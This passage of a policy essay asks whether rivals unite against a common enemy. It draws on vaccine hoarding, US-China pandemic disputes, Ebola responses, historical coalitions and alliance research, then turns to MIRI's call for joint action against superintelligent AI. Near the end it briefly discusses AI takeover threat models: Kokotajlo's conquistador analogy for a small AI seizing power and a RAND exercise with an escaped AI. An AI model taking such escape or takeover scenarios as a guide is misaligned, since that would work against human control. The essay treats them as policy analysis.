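EU members shared vaccine more successfully among themselves. The Commission bought it for all 27 countries and offered it in proportion to population, so Bulgaria and Germany could start vaccinating on almost the same day. Small members expected to lose a bidding war, and large ones feared it would damage the union. Germany nevertheless arranged 30 million extra BioNTech doses for itself. But EU members already had a common institution that could sign contracts for them, a shared budget and many other joint dealings that a quarrel would have damaged, while COVAX had to build all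 its arrangements during the emergency.

### Did governments owe their own citizens more?

The case for vaccinating a country's own citizens first starts from a government's ordinary duties to them. Citizens elect their government, fund it and obey its rules, and in 2020 many had given up their work and freedom of movement because it told them to. They could reasonably expect it to protect them before it protected people in other countries. A health minister would have struggled to justify sending vaccine abroad while elderly people were dying at home.

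There is also a practical argument that national priority increased the world's vaccine supply and eventually benefited poorer countries too. The United States committed more than $10 billion to vaccine companies in 2020, when the vaccines might still have failed. This paid for large trials and for factories to start production before regulators had approved anything. Governments spent so freely partly because they expected to get doses first. If the doses had gone into a common pool, each government might have waited for the others to pay, as donors did during smallpox eradication.

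Critics mostly accept that governments may favour their own people, and ask how far they may go in doing so. In *An ethical framework for global vaccine allocation*, Emanuel, Persad and colleagues (2020) argue that a government may keep enough vaccine to ensure that each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, but should then release doses that could prevent serious harm elsewhere. Their plan first aims to prevent early deaths, so the doses would go where they could save the most years of life.

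Delta made this limit much less demanding. If each patient would infect six others in a population without immunity, the formula in the smallpox section gives a threshold of about 83% immune, and COVID-19 vaccines didn't fully stop transmission. A rich country could have kept nearly all its vaccine and stayed within the limit. Several of the same authors later proposed a different limit, under which a government may keep vaccine until deaths at home are no worse than in a bad flu season. By that standard, many rich countries should have begun sharing by the summer of 2021. They were vaccinating healthy teenagers then, while nurses in Africa were still waiting for a first dose.

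Paying early for factories may entitle a government to the first doses, but it doesn't obviously entitle it to five times what its people can use. Moore and colleagues also suggest that giving priority to the countries that paid may have held back later production, because those countries had little reason to finance more capacity once they had enough vaccine. The hardest question to settle is how much governments would have invested without the promise of being first. They would surely have invested something, since each month of lockdown cost rich economies far more than the vaccines did.

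### When doses became plentiful

Rich countries became more generous as their own demand fell. In June 2021 the G7, a group of large rich democracies, promised a billion doses to poorer countries. Taylor's *What the latest Global COVID-19 Summit achieved (and missed)* counted 953 million doses donated or promised by the time of an American-led summit that September, compared with 15 billion bought. The totals kept growing. The Lowy Institute's *Pledged vaccine donations* reports that the United States had given or promised 3.3 doses per resident, Australia 2.3 and France 1.8.

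The timing supports scarcity as an explanation, because governments that guarded their doses in January 2021 were looking for places to send them by the end of the year. But some of the early hoarding had little to do with immediate need. In the spring of 2021, the United States was holding millions of doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine, which its regulator had not approved, mainly in case something went wrong with the other vaccines. It lent about four million doses to Mexico and Canada in March and promised in April to share up to 60 million.

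Donors also tended to give what they no longer wanted. Many doses arrived too close to their expiry date to reach rural clinics in time. Poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses in December 2021 alone, according to UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency. *Charity or empowerment?* adds that many governments chose recipients for diplomatic reasons rather than by need. The Soviet Union had made smallpox vaccine for export, but COVID-19 donors were giving away leftovers and couldn't predict how many they would have or when.

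By early 2022 COVAX had more vaccine on offer than countries were ready to accept. The vaccine shortage had given way to shortages of freezers, trained staff and people willing to be vaccinated. Many people had by then recovered from the disease without a vaccine.

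## How did the United States, China and Russia treat each other in the pandemic?

Governments kept vaccines from allies as well as rivals, so the hoarding of 2021 is weak evidence about rivalry. Other forms of cooperation didn't require giving up doses. China could publish a virus's genetic code and still use it, and the United States had nothing to lose by not undermining confidence in Chinese vaccines. Yet the great powers withheld information and blamed each other for the virus, and some secretly discouraged people from taking a rival's vaccine.

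### What China disclosed in January 2020

Chinese scientists identified the virus quickly. By 27 December 2019, the company Vision Medicals had pieced together most of its genome, and Wuhan officials soon knew about it. Associated Press' *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020) traces the next few weeks through interviews, internal documents and recordings of WHO meetings. The table combines its dates with those in Associated Press' *China didn't warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020).

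| January 2020 | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | Three government laboratories decode the virus, and the health ministry forbids laboratories to publish without permission | No genome |
| 11–12 | – | A Shanghai laboratory publishes the genome first, and government laboratories follow a day later |
| Mid-January | Top officials conclude that they probably face a pandemic and order preparations | Officials play down the danger |
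| 20 | – | Officials warn that the virus spreads between people |
| 30 | – | The WHO declares a global emergency |

Because of the delay, scientists in Thailand who found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. China then took at least two more weeks to give the WHO detailed data on patients. The WHO's head in China complained privately that his office was getting information only 15 minutes before state television broadcast it. In public the WHO kept praising China, most likely to get more information, because it cannot force a government to report.

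Between 2 and 30 January the outbreak grew 100 to 200 times larger, more than tripling each week, so even a short delay allowed many more infections. But an earlier warning would have helped only governments that acted on it, and many, including the American one, wasted weeks of their own. Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19* reports that an independent review criticised China's response in January but also found that every country with a likely case should have started containment immediately.

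There is little sign that China held back the virus's genome to hurt its rivals. The Associated Press blames the delay on tight control of information and competition between Chinese health institutions, and Chinese people were the most exposed to its effects.

The origin of the virus is still unresolved. The first known cases were in Wuhan, and the two main explanations are that the virus passed to people from animals or that it escaped from a laboratory. In 2025 a WHO expert group said that most of the available evidence pointed to animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the data the group requested. That year the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP report on how the search for the coronavirus origins* describes how the Chinese government froze meaningful research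 into the origin within weeks of the outbreak, while publicly supporting an open inquiry. This secrecy doesn't show which explanation is right, since a government might want to hide either a badly run animal market or a badly run laboratory.

### Masks, blame and the WHO

At first the rivals helped each other. In February 2020 the American government flew almost 18 tons of donated masks, gowns and other supplies to China. By the end of March American hospitals were running short, and planes were bringing protective equipment from China, most of it bought rather than donated. On 1 April a Russian military aircraft delivered masks and ventilators to New York. A company under American sanctions had made the ventilators, and American hospitals never used them, partly because the same model was suspected of causing two fatal hospital fires in Russia. The United States sent 200 ventilators to Russia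 soon afterwards.

These shipments were small, and each sender got some publicity from them. Meanwhile, the United States and China were arguing over who had caused the pandemic. In March 2020 Chinese officials suggested, without evidence, that an American soldier had brought the virus to Wuhan or that it came from an army laboratory in Maryland. President Trump started calling it the "China virus" and said he was responding to that accusation.

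Trump also accused the WHO of helping China to hide the outbreak. In May he announced that the United States was cutting ties with it, and in July his government gave formal notice of withdrawal, to take effect a year later. The recordings don't support his accusation, since they show WHO officials struggling to get information out of Beijing. He had a better case that the WHO's public praise of China had misled people, but leaving would not have given the United States more Chinese data. President Biden cancelled the withdrawal on his first day in office, in January 2021.

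### Vaccines and influence

In May 2020 President Xi Jinping promised that a Chinese vaccine would be a "global public good". In a speech that July, the Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, said that he had pleaded with Xi for priority access to the vaccine and that the Philippines would not challenge China's claims in the South China Sea. Days later China granted the request. Nobody has shown that Duterte gave way on the sea claims in exchange for vaccines, but American commanders saw the Philippines, a US ally, moving away from the United States.

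Russia approved its own vaccine, Sputnik V, in August 2020, before large trials, and offered it around the world. The American health department later listed persuading Brazil to reject Sputnik V among its achievements for 2020. Brazil's regulator refused to allow imports in April 2021, but it cited missing safety data, and Brazilian officials denied that Washington had influenced them.

The Pentagon went further, as Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) revealed. From spring 2020, soldiers and contractors in Florida used fake social media accounts to pose as Filipinos and call Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines fake or untrustworthy. Reuters found at least 300 such accounts on X. The campaign spread to Central Asia and the Middle East, where posts exploited fears that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin, which many Muslims avoid.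 Sinovac, whose vaccine reached the Philippines first, said its product contained no pig material.

At least six senior American diplomats objected. Diplomats could once have stopped such a campaign, but a secret order the defence secretary signed in 2019 let commanders bypass them in operations against China and Russia. Facebook warned the military in the summer of 2020 and the new White House in early 2021. That spring the White House ordered an end to anti-vaccine messages, though some continued through April.

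One officer involved told Reuters that the United States had done badly at sharing vaccine with its partners, and that "what was left to us was to throw shade on China's". Because the United States had few doses to offer in 2020 and early 2021, disparaging China's vaccine was an easier way to compete. Doing so made it harder to protect people whom Washington was not yet ready to supply.

A Pentagon official confirmed that the campaign had taken place, but the number of people it harmed is unknown. By June 2021 only 2.1 million of the 114 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated, and Duterte was threatening to jail people who refused. But doses had been arriving for only a few months, and many Filipinos already distrusted vaccines because of a scare over a dengue vaccine introduced there in 2016. The fake accounts together had tens of thousands of followers, and Reuters could not establish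 how many people saw the posts or refused a vaccine because of them.

In this campaign, as in the Soviet smallpox weapons programme, a country's military worked against its own health officials, though the Soviet programme did not interfere with vaccination. In February 2021 the United States pledged $4 billion to COVAX while its military was still using online accounts to attack a vaccine that some poorer countries relied on.

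The evidence against Russia is less direct. In March 2021 American officials said that four websites guided by Russian intelligence had exaggerated the dangers of Pfizer's vaccine. Russia denied the accusation. The following month the European Union's diplomatic service accused Russian and Chinese state media of similar behaviour. That August Facebook removed about 300 accounts run by Fazze, a marketing firm working mainly from Russia. Some of the accounts had claimed that AstraZeneca's vaccine would turn people into chimpanzees. Facebook did not establish who had hired the firm, and the posts attracted little attention.

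The United States and the Soviet Union treated each other's vaccines better during the Cold War. Four researchers wrote in Newsday that the American virologist Albert Sabin sent the virus strains for his polio vaccine to a Soviet colleague, Mikhail Chumakov, who tested the vaccine on 10 million children in 1959. The United States licensed it in 1962. But Sabin and Chumakov were promoting the same product, while in 2020 each power had its own vaccine and could lose influence if a rival's did well.

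### Ebola in 2014

Six years before COVID-19, the United States and China worked together against an Ebola epidemic. Ebola broke out in Guinea in March 2014, spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone, and killed more than 11,000 people. According to Aboaf's *U.S.-China Collaboration in Combating the 2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa*, the response was the largest health operation on the ground that either country had ever mounted abroad.

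Gayle Smith, who led the White House's work on Ebola, recalls in *How Foes Can Defeat a Common Enemy* that the most urgent need that September was for mobile laboratories to test people in rural areas. She and a colleague visited the Chinese ambassador, Cui Tiankai, and showed him a graph of how cases would climb if nothing changed. She told him that only two countries were big enough to bend the curve. In November he brought her a photograph of American soldiers unloading mobile laboratories from Chinese planes.

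The two countries also backed a UN Security Council resolution on the epidemic, and both built treatment units. Rice (2020), who was President Obama's national security adviser during the epidemic, recalls in *Six Crises* that staff from both countries worked together at a Chinese laboratory in Sierra Leone. But although the two militaries attended the same planning meetings, they did not coordinate in practice. China also gave far less than the United States, which sent 3,000 troops.

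The meeting with Cui may have mattered less than Smith's account suggests, because China had been sending aid since May and was already increasing it. She lists other motives that Beijing probably had. It had learned from the 2003 SARS epidemic how fast a virus can spread, it had investments and thousands of workers in West Africa, and it wanted to be recognized as a responsible power.

### What had changed by 2020?

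Smith gives most weight to how leaders defined the problem. Obama wanted China's help because it would end the epidemic sooner, and he kept the issue separate from disputes over trade and Taiwan. In 2020, some leaders treated the virus as part of the rivalry between the powers. That rivalry had also become harsher, and Smith says cooperation had already declined by 2018, when Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had cut its staff in China from about 47 to 14 in the three years before COVID-19, so fewer Americans were there to hear an early warning from a Chinese colleague.

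But the two epidemics also differed in ways that no leader chose. Ebola started in West Africa, so neither the United States nor China had to defend itself against blame. It killed very few people in either country, and China could send a laboratory to Sierra Leone without leaving any American patient worse off. COVID-19 began in China and killed more than a million Americans. Obama might have found it much harder to keep COVID-19 separate from the rest of his China policy.

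A new Ebola outbreak in Congo, declared in May 2026, offers a rough test. It again began in a third country, and no approved vaccine exists for this strain, so countries had none to hoard. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, citing the WHO, reported more than 7,000 confirmed cases in Congo by mid-September (*Chinese medical experts share frontline experience in tackling Africa's second-largest Ebola outbreak*, 2026). The outbreak took 40 days to pass 1,000 cases, compared with 235 days in 2018.

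The United States and China both sent help for the Ebola outbreak in Congo. China's first team left on 2 June (Anadolu, *China sends medical experts to DR Congo to help combat Ebola outbreak*, 2026), and the affected region has many Chinese-backed mines (Nyabiage, *Chinese team arrives in DR Congo to help fight Ebola*, 2026). American money arrived at least as fast as in earlier outbreaks, but the United States worked differently with its international partners (KFF, *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time*, 2026). It had left the WHO by then and sent no formal delegation to the emergency meetings in Geneva (Perfil, *El brote mortal de ébola en África expone el vacío*). It isn't clear whether American and Chinese staff coordinated in Congo, but no cooperation as visible as their shared laboratory in 2014 has emerged. Both countries still seem to have had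 self-interested reasons to help, but they seem to have lost the habit of doing so together.

American cuts may also have let the outbreak grow undetected. Aid to Congo fell from $1.4 billion in 2024 to $451 million in 2025, according to a campaigner quoted in Semafor's *Ebola outbreak prompts scrutiny of Trump cuts* (2026). The International Rescue Committee blames such cuts for late detection, while a State Department official denies that any of the lost programmes would have detected the virus (Kent and Hansler, 2026, *US funding cuts have hampered response to the deadly Ebola crisis*). The WHO's list of causes includes the unusual strain, poor rural clinics and armed conflict.

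### The Pandemic Agreement

The WHO's members tried to fix some of these failures with a treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which their assembly adopted in May 2025. China supported it and promised the WHO an extra $500 million over five years. Russia abstained in the main vote. The United States took no part, because Trump had ordered a second withdrawal from the WHO when he returned to office that January. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026.

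The treaty's central bargain is in an annex that negotiators left for later. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return get a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their output, at least half of it donated, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet critical of the treaty.

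This might encourage a government to report an outbreak that it would otherwise hide, because it would get something in return. Poorer countries doubt that they would receive what they were promised. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* explains that rich countries want companies to be able to use the sequences anonymously. It would then be impossible to make a company hand over vaccine, because nobody would know that it had used a sequence. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that in September 2026 negotiators were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part, and even what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential".

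The annex was due in May 2026. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that three more rounds will follow between January and March, with a new target of May 2027. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. It would not bind the United States, where Pfizer and Moderna are based, unless the country joined.

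## Do other cases of a common enemy show the same pattern?

Rivals who united against a common enemy are much easier to find in history books than rivals who never did, because coalitions signed treaties and fought battles. A list of coalitions, such as MIRI's, therefore can't show how often a common enemy brings rivals together.

Suppose a historian lists ten coalitions that rivals formed against a common enemy. You can't tell from the list how often rivals unite, because it would be the same whether they had faced a common enemy 12 times and united in 83% of cases or faced one 200 times and united in 5%. This error is called a *selection effect*, and it arises here because researchers choose cases where rivals cooperated and leave the failures uncounted.

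Counting the failures isn't simple either. Britain and the Soviet Union failed to unite against Hitler in 1939 but succeeded in 1941, which could be counted as one case or two. If two rivals both ignored a danger, historians may never have thought of it as a missed alliance.

The four cases below are too few to give a success rate, but their outcomes range from a failure to unite to years of routine contact.

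| | Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan | Aztecs and Tlaxcala against Spain | Navies against Somali pirates | United States and Russia against Islamic State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did both see the threat as theirs? | Yes, by 1937 | No | Yes | Partly |
| Did helping the rival cost safety or power? | Yes, a great deal | Yes | Very little | Yes, in deciding who would rule Syria |
| Could each check what the other did? | Poorly | Poorly | Easily | Aircraft yes, ground forces less so |
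| Were separate deals possible? | Yes | Tlaxcala made one | Only ransoms | Yes, locally |
| Was there an agreed end point? | Japan's defeat, but nothing about who would govern | No | No, but any navy could leave | No |

### The Chinese united front

When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government had been fighting the Communists for four years, and Chiang wanted to defeat them before fighting Japan. In December 1936 one of his own generals, Zhang Xueliang, kidnapped him to make him change course. Japan launched a full invasion the following July. The Communists then placed their troops under nominal Nationalist command, as the Eighth Route Army and the New Fourth Army, and the government paid part of their costs.

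The partners soon competed for the countryside behind Japanese lines. In October 1940 Communist troops defeated a larger Nationalist force in Jiangsu province, and the government ordered the Communist New Fourth Army to move north of the Yangtze river. In January 1941 Nationalist troops surrounded the army's headquarters column of about 9,000 people and killed or captured most of them. The Nationalists said the column had disobeyed its orders, and the Communists called the attack treachery. The government stopped its payments to the Communists and tightened a blockade of their main base. But neither side declared the alliance over, and full civil war did not resume until 1946. Japan held much of the richest part of China, and the Soviet Union, which had been arming Chiang, wanted both parties to keep fighting the Japanese.

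Each side also saved forces for later. Chiang kept several hundred thousand soldiers around the Communist base in the north-west. The Communists launched large attacks on Japanese railways and garrisons in August 1940, suffered terrible reprisals, and mostly avoided big battles afterwards. By their own count, their regular forces grew from under 50,000 in 1937 to about 900,000 in 1945. Still, both sides did fight the Japanese. The Nationalists lost many of their best troops at Shanghai in 1937 and fought most of the major battles, while the Communists had few of the heavy weapons that such battles required.

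Niou and Zeigler, in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* (2019), argue that distrust can make an alliance stronger. In their model, two allies and an outsider divide their resources between fighting and everything else. A side's chance of winning equals its share of the total fighting effort, and victorious allies split the loser's remaining wealth according to what each contributed. With three equally rich players, the formulas imply that two friendly allies each put about 30% of their resources into fighting, while the outsider puts in 74%. The alliance is twice as rich as its enemy but wins 44% of the time, because each ally leaves too much of the fighting to the other. If the allies also fear fighting each other, they contribute more and win more often.

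The model only partly fits China. Both parties did build up their armies, but in the model, effort against the outsider also strengthens an ally against its partner. A division that Chiang lost fighting Japan was no use to him in the civil war, so both sides had good reason to raise troops and then keep them out of battle.

Some on the Chinese side also dealt separately with Japan. Wang Jingwei, a senior Nationalist and rival of Chiang, broke with the government in 1938 and led a regime under Japanese control from 1940. Chiang's agents and Communist intelligence officers had secret contacts with the Japanese or with Wang's side, although historians disagree about how serious these were. When Japan surrendered in August 1945, the Nationalists and Communists raced to take over the territory its army had held.

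### Tlaxcala's choice in Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Aztec empire, centred on the island city of Tenochtitlan, dominated the region but had never conquered Tlaxcala, a nearby state it had surrounded and cut off from salt and cotton. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés for a couple of weeks, failed to destroy his force, and then joined him against the Aztecs.

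The Tlaxcalans had a chance to abandon their alliance with Cortés in the summer of 1520, after the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of them. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, wounded and hungry, and Aztec envoys proposed that the two peoples unite against the foreigners. A Tlaxcalan general, Xicotencatl the Younger, wanted to accept. The other leaders refused and stayed with Cortés, who, according to later Tlaxcalan accounts, had promised them spoils, control of neighbouring cities and freedom from tribute.

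In hindsight, the Tlaxcalans made a separate deal with the more dangerous enemy, the Spaniards. But in 1520 they had been enemies of the Aztecs for generations and had known the Spaniards for only about a year. They also had little reason to trust an Aztec promise made in an emergency. Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521 to fewer than a thousand Spaniards and many tens of thousands of indigenous fighters, after smallpox had killed its new ruler and a large part of its population. Tlaxcala kept some self-government and other privileges under Spanish rule, but over the next century epidemics killed most of the people of central Mexico, including in Tlaxcala.

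Historians disagree about how much the alliance contributed to the Spanish victory. Matthew Restall argues that Spanish writers exaggerated their own part in what was largely a war between indigenous states. Camilla Townsend gives more weight to steel, horses and ships, and to the Spaniards who kept arriving by sea. In her view, indigenous leaders made sensible judgments about a power they couldn't keep out for ever. If she is right, accepting the Aztec offer might only have delayed the conquest.

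In his 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used the conquest to argue that small groups with only moderately better technology and diplomacy have sometimes taken over large regions quickly. He concluded that an AI system might not need overwhelming superiority to do the same. Tlaxcala's decision supports his point about diplomacy, and it shows how much the few hundred Spaniards depended on local armies. Cortés also benefited from reinforcements and, by chance, an epidemic.

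### Patrols against Somali pirates

Somali pirates attacked more than 100 ships in 2008. That June the UN Security Council allowed foreign navies to pursue them into Somali waters with the consent of Somalia's government. The European Union, NATO and an American-led coalition sent warships. Russia, China, India and Iran also sent warships but kept them under their own command.

The navies cooperated loosely. From late 2008, officers from many of them met in Bahrain to compare plans. Merchant ships used an agreed corridor through the Gulf of Aden, and from 2012 China, India and Japan coordinated their convoy timetables. American and Chinese ships held a joint anti-piracy exercise in September 2012. Even hostile governments benefited from each other's patrols. In January 2012, an American destroyer freed 13 Iranian fishermen from pirates, days after Iran had warned an American aircraft carrier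 not to return to the Persian Gulf.

The International Maritime Bureau, which tracks piracy for the shipping industry, counted 237 attacks by Somali pirates in 2011, 75 in 2012 and 15 in 2013. Many merchant ships had begun to carry armed guards and take other precautions, so the decline was not due to the navies alone.

The patrols against pirates were about as easy as joint action between rivals gets. Each patrol helped even if other countries did nothing, and anyone could see whether a country had sent a warship. Pirates hijacked ships of any flag for ransom, so no government could hope to turn them against a rival. China gained experience of operating far from home, and in 2017 it opened its first overseas military base nearby, in Djibouti. But piracy gave it a reason to be in the region that Washington could hardly dispute.

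The rivals did not unite against a more political enemy in almost the same waters. In November 2023 the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group aligned with Iran, began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea. The United States and Britain bombed the group, while China and Russia stayed out. Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that the Houthis had promised China and Russia safe passage for their ships, but days later the Houthis hit a Chinese-owned tanker.

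### The war on Islamic State

Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014, and the United States assembled a coalition against it. Iran armed Iraqi militias that fought the same enemy, so the two rivals both helped Iraq's government without working together directly. Russia started bombing in Syria in September 2015, mainly to save the government of Bashar al-Assad. It called this a campaign against terrorism, but many of its early strikes hit rebels other than Islamic State, including some the United States supported.

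American and Russian pilots were now flying combat missions in the same airspace. On 20 October 2015 the two defence ministries signed rules for avoiding collisions and set up a telephone line between their commanders. The Pentagon stressed that the two militaries would not share intelligence or targets. Neither side had to accept the other's aims in Syria. Both would lose from a collision, and each could use radar to check whether the other's aircraft were following the rules. The rules only kept the two campaigns out of each other's way, so they weren't really joint action against Islamic State.

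In September 2016 the two governments tried to cooperate more closely. They agreed that, after a week of reduced violence, they would set up a joint centre to coordinate strikes on jihadists. The plan collapsed within days, after coalition aircraft killed dozens of Syrian soldiers, apparently by mistake, and an attack that Washington blamed on Russia destroyed an aid convoy near Aleppo.

The collision rules outlasted it, although Russia twice announced in 2017 that it was suspending them in protest at American attacks on Assad's forces. The telephone line also had limits. In February 2018 fighters loyal to Assad, including Russian mercenaries, advanced on American troops in eastern Syria. Russian officers told the Americans over the line that the force wasn't theirs, and American aircraft then killed many of the attackers.

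The rivalry between Turkey and the Syrian Kurds interrupted the campaign against Islamic State most directly. The Kurds did much of the coalition's ground fighting, but Turkey regarded their main militia as terrorists. When Turkey attacked the Kurdish district of Afrin in January 2018, Kurdish fighters left the front against Islamic State to defend the district, and the offensive on that front paused. Islamic State lost its last territory in March 2019, and Turkey attacked the Kurds again that October.

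### What larger samples show

Researchers can reduce the selection effect by studying every pair of countries over a long period, whether or not they cooperated. Many of these studies test *structural balance theory*, which grew out of the psychologist Fritz Heider's work. *Structural balance in complex networks* (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026) explains that the theory gives each friendship a plus sign and each enmity a minus sign, then multiplies the three signs in a group of three. If the product is positive, the group is balanced and should last. Two friends with a common enemy give (+) × (−) × (−), which is positive. Two rivals with a common enemy give (−) × (−) × (−), which is negative, so the theory predicts that one of the three hostile relationships will change.

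Oishi and Sakuwa (2020), in *Structural balance of alliance and rivalry networks in international relations*, mapped alliances and rivalries for every year from 1816 to 2009. They compared each map with versions that randomly shuffled which ties were alliances and which were rivalries. Balanced triangles, such as two allies with a common rival, were more common than chance before 1867 and after 1941, but not clearly so in between. However, unbalanced triangles hardly ever broke up faster than chance would predict. Countries seem to have chosen new friends and enemies fairly consistently with their existing ones, but there was little sign that a common enemy reconciled existing rivals.

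Some features of the method make this hard to apply to wartime coalitions. Three allies also count as a balanced triangle, so large blocs such as NATO raise the number of balanced triangles even if no rivals have reconciled. Oishi and Sakuwa also counted two countries that were both allies and rivals as hostile, so their count misses partnerships like Roosevelt's with Stalin.

The results are somewhat different when hostility is measured by military disputes instead of rivalries. *Nonparametric Inference for Balance in Signed Networks* (Chen, Wang and Tang, 2024) measures it this way for 1911–1945, divided into five-year periods. It finds more balance than expected by chance in every period except 1936–1940, when trios of mutually hostile countries were unusually common. Britain, France and the Soviet Union failed to unite in those years. Doreian and Mrvar followed the international system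 from 1946 to 1999 and found decisive evidence against the idea that it moves towards balance.

Sharing an enemy doesn't reliably prevent conflict between countries, either. Maoz, Terris and colleagues (2007), in *What is the enemy of my enemy?*, examined international relations from 1816 to 2001. Countries with the same enemies and allies were disproportionately likely to be both allies and enemies of each other, and these contradictory relationships made conflict more likely. Such relationships were more common between neighbours and between countries of similar strength, and less common between democracies or countries with close economic ties. Niou and Zeigler cite a count of 135 militarised conflicts between allies over the same period. However, *Structural equivalence and international conflict* found that strategic affinity between two countries consistently made conflict between them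 less likely.

In *Security, bargaining, and the end of interstate rivalry*, Bennett (1996) found that external military threats made rivalries between 1816 and 1988 more likely to end. In his later study of 63 long rivalries, *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration*, the effect depended on how he measured the threat.

Lee (2020), in *Beyond a Dyadic Approach*, studied 371 rivalries between 1900 and 2001, of which 296 had ended. They lasted 21 years on average. In one model from her early results, rivalries ended at about a quarter of the usual rate (a hazard ratio of 0.259) when the two countries shared an enemy that was also a rival of both. In another, rivalries between countries with a common friend ended at about five times the usual rate (a hazard ratio of 5.177). The common-enemy result is the opposite of what balance theory predicts. A plausible reason is that countries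 with several enemies tend to live in dangerous regions, where every rivalry is hard to end. Lee (2023), in *Triangles, Major Powers, and Rivalry Duration*, later concluded that common enemies matter mainly for rivalries between a major power and a minor one, which leaves little evidence about pairs of great powers.

The most encouraging result comes from *The Effects of Rivalry on Rivalry* (Akcinaroglu, Radziszewski and Diehl, 2014), which found that a state facing a few severe threats prefers to accommodate its other rivals. Britain's welcome to Stalin in 1941 fits this finding. But a concession only frees a government to deal with the greater danger, and the rival may still do nothing to help.

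Together, the studies suggest that a common enemy sometimes helps rivals make peace but is a poor predictor of it. They provide less evidence about joint action, because two countries can fight the same enemy without a formal alliance and without ending their rivalry. The common enemies in these studies are hostile states, not diseases or pirates.

### The CSIS and Brookings cases

In November 2022 two Washington think tanks, CSIS and Brookings, began a joint project on how the United States and China could work together despite their rivalry. They commissioned four historical studies, which covered smallpox, American-Soviet cooperation in the Cold War, American-Chinese work on HIV/AIDS, and the 2014 Ebola response. In March 2024 they also brought American and Chinese experts together in Italy for four days to discuss farming and climate change.

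CSIS's *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition* concludes that rivals cooperated because it served their interests at home or abroad, and that leaders' decisions made room for officials and scientists to work together. Its recent example is fentanyl, which traffickers make with the help of Chinese chemicals. A bipartisan group of US senators raised the problem forcefully with President Xi in October 2023, and a month later he and President Biden agreed to strengthen police cooperation. American overdose deaths fell over the following year, but CSIS doesn't establish how much the agreement contributed. CSIS also recommends working through neutral organisations, since neither government likes to join a programme led by the other.

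The project chose its historical cases because rivals had cooperated in them. This is a sensible way to learn how cooperation works, but it can't show that self-interest or leaders' support is enough to produce it. Suppose rivals cooperated in 10 cases out of 100, and cooperation served both sides' interests in all 10. If it would also have served both sides in 60 of the other 90, then rivals with a shared interest cooperated in only 10 cases out of 70, or 14%.

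The failures in earlier sections suggest that self-interest is a weak predictor of cooperation. Britain, France and the Soviet Union all had a strong interest in stopping Hitler in 1939, yet they failed to form an alliance. The finding about leaders fits this case better, since Chamberlain never much wanted the Soviet alliance and his reluctance slowed the talks. But the smallpox campaign suggests that leaders may help most by approving the work and then leaving it alone.

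## Does this history carry over to a rogue AI?

A common enemy has been a poor predictor of cooperation between rivals, but none of the enemies in those studies could have destroyed every country at once. MIRI bases its case on this difference, arguing that the United States and China should unite against superintelligent AI because it could destroy them both. It considers the threat at least as serious as the Nazis. It also notes that the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual GDP at the peak. Governments have spent enormous sums to defeat a danger they believed in, and MIRI expects its own plan to cost much less.

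The first section's free-riding example gives this argument some support. A state that helped gave up 3, and its help was worth 2 to each state, so both stayed out. If the danger were twice as serious, the same help might be worth 4 to each. A state would then gain 1 by helping even if its rival did nothing, so it would no longer be tempted to free-ride. But a government that thought there was only a 50% chance that the danger was real would value its help at 2 on average, and would stay out again. In one future that MIRI finds plausible, either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has only enough doubt to hesitate.

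### Stopping development or fighting a loose system

MIRI is defending an international halt to AI development, which might have to last for decades. The coalitions on its list are better evidence about fighting a system that has already escaped than about a halt, because most of them formed against an enemy that was already attacking. A halt would require governments to give up something they want before any attack had happened. MIRI expects some companies and governments to pursue superintelligence whatever the risks, so its coalition would have to prevent anyone from building it. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considers even an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

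MIRI concedes that critics could reasonably say the threat isn't clear, external or possible to defeat. It replies that the threat will become clearer with time, and that people can easily imagine a data centre full of artificial geniuses as a hostile foreign country and imagine defeating it. The point about defeating it is weaker for an AI that is already loose. In the RAND exercise, many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread as widely as it did in the scenario, and rivals have little reason to contribute to a fight they expect to lose.

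In GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), Thomas Greminger, who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that no responsible country wants a catastrophe and that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get even strategic rivals to negotiate. He cites earlier cooperation on the ozone layer, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation, and a recent UN convention against cybercrime. He supports a light global compact with common definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and ways to respond collectively.

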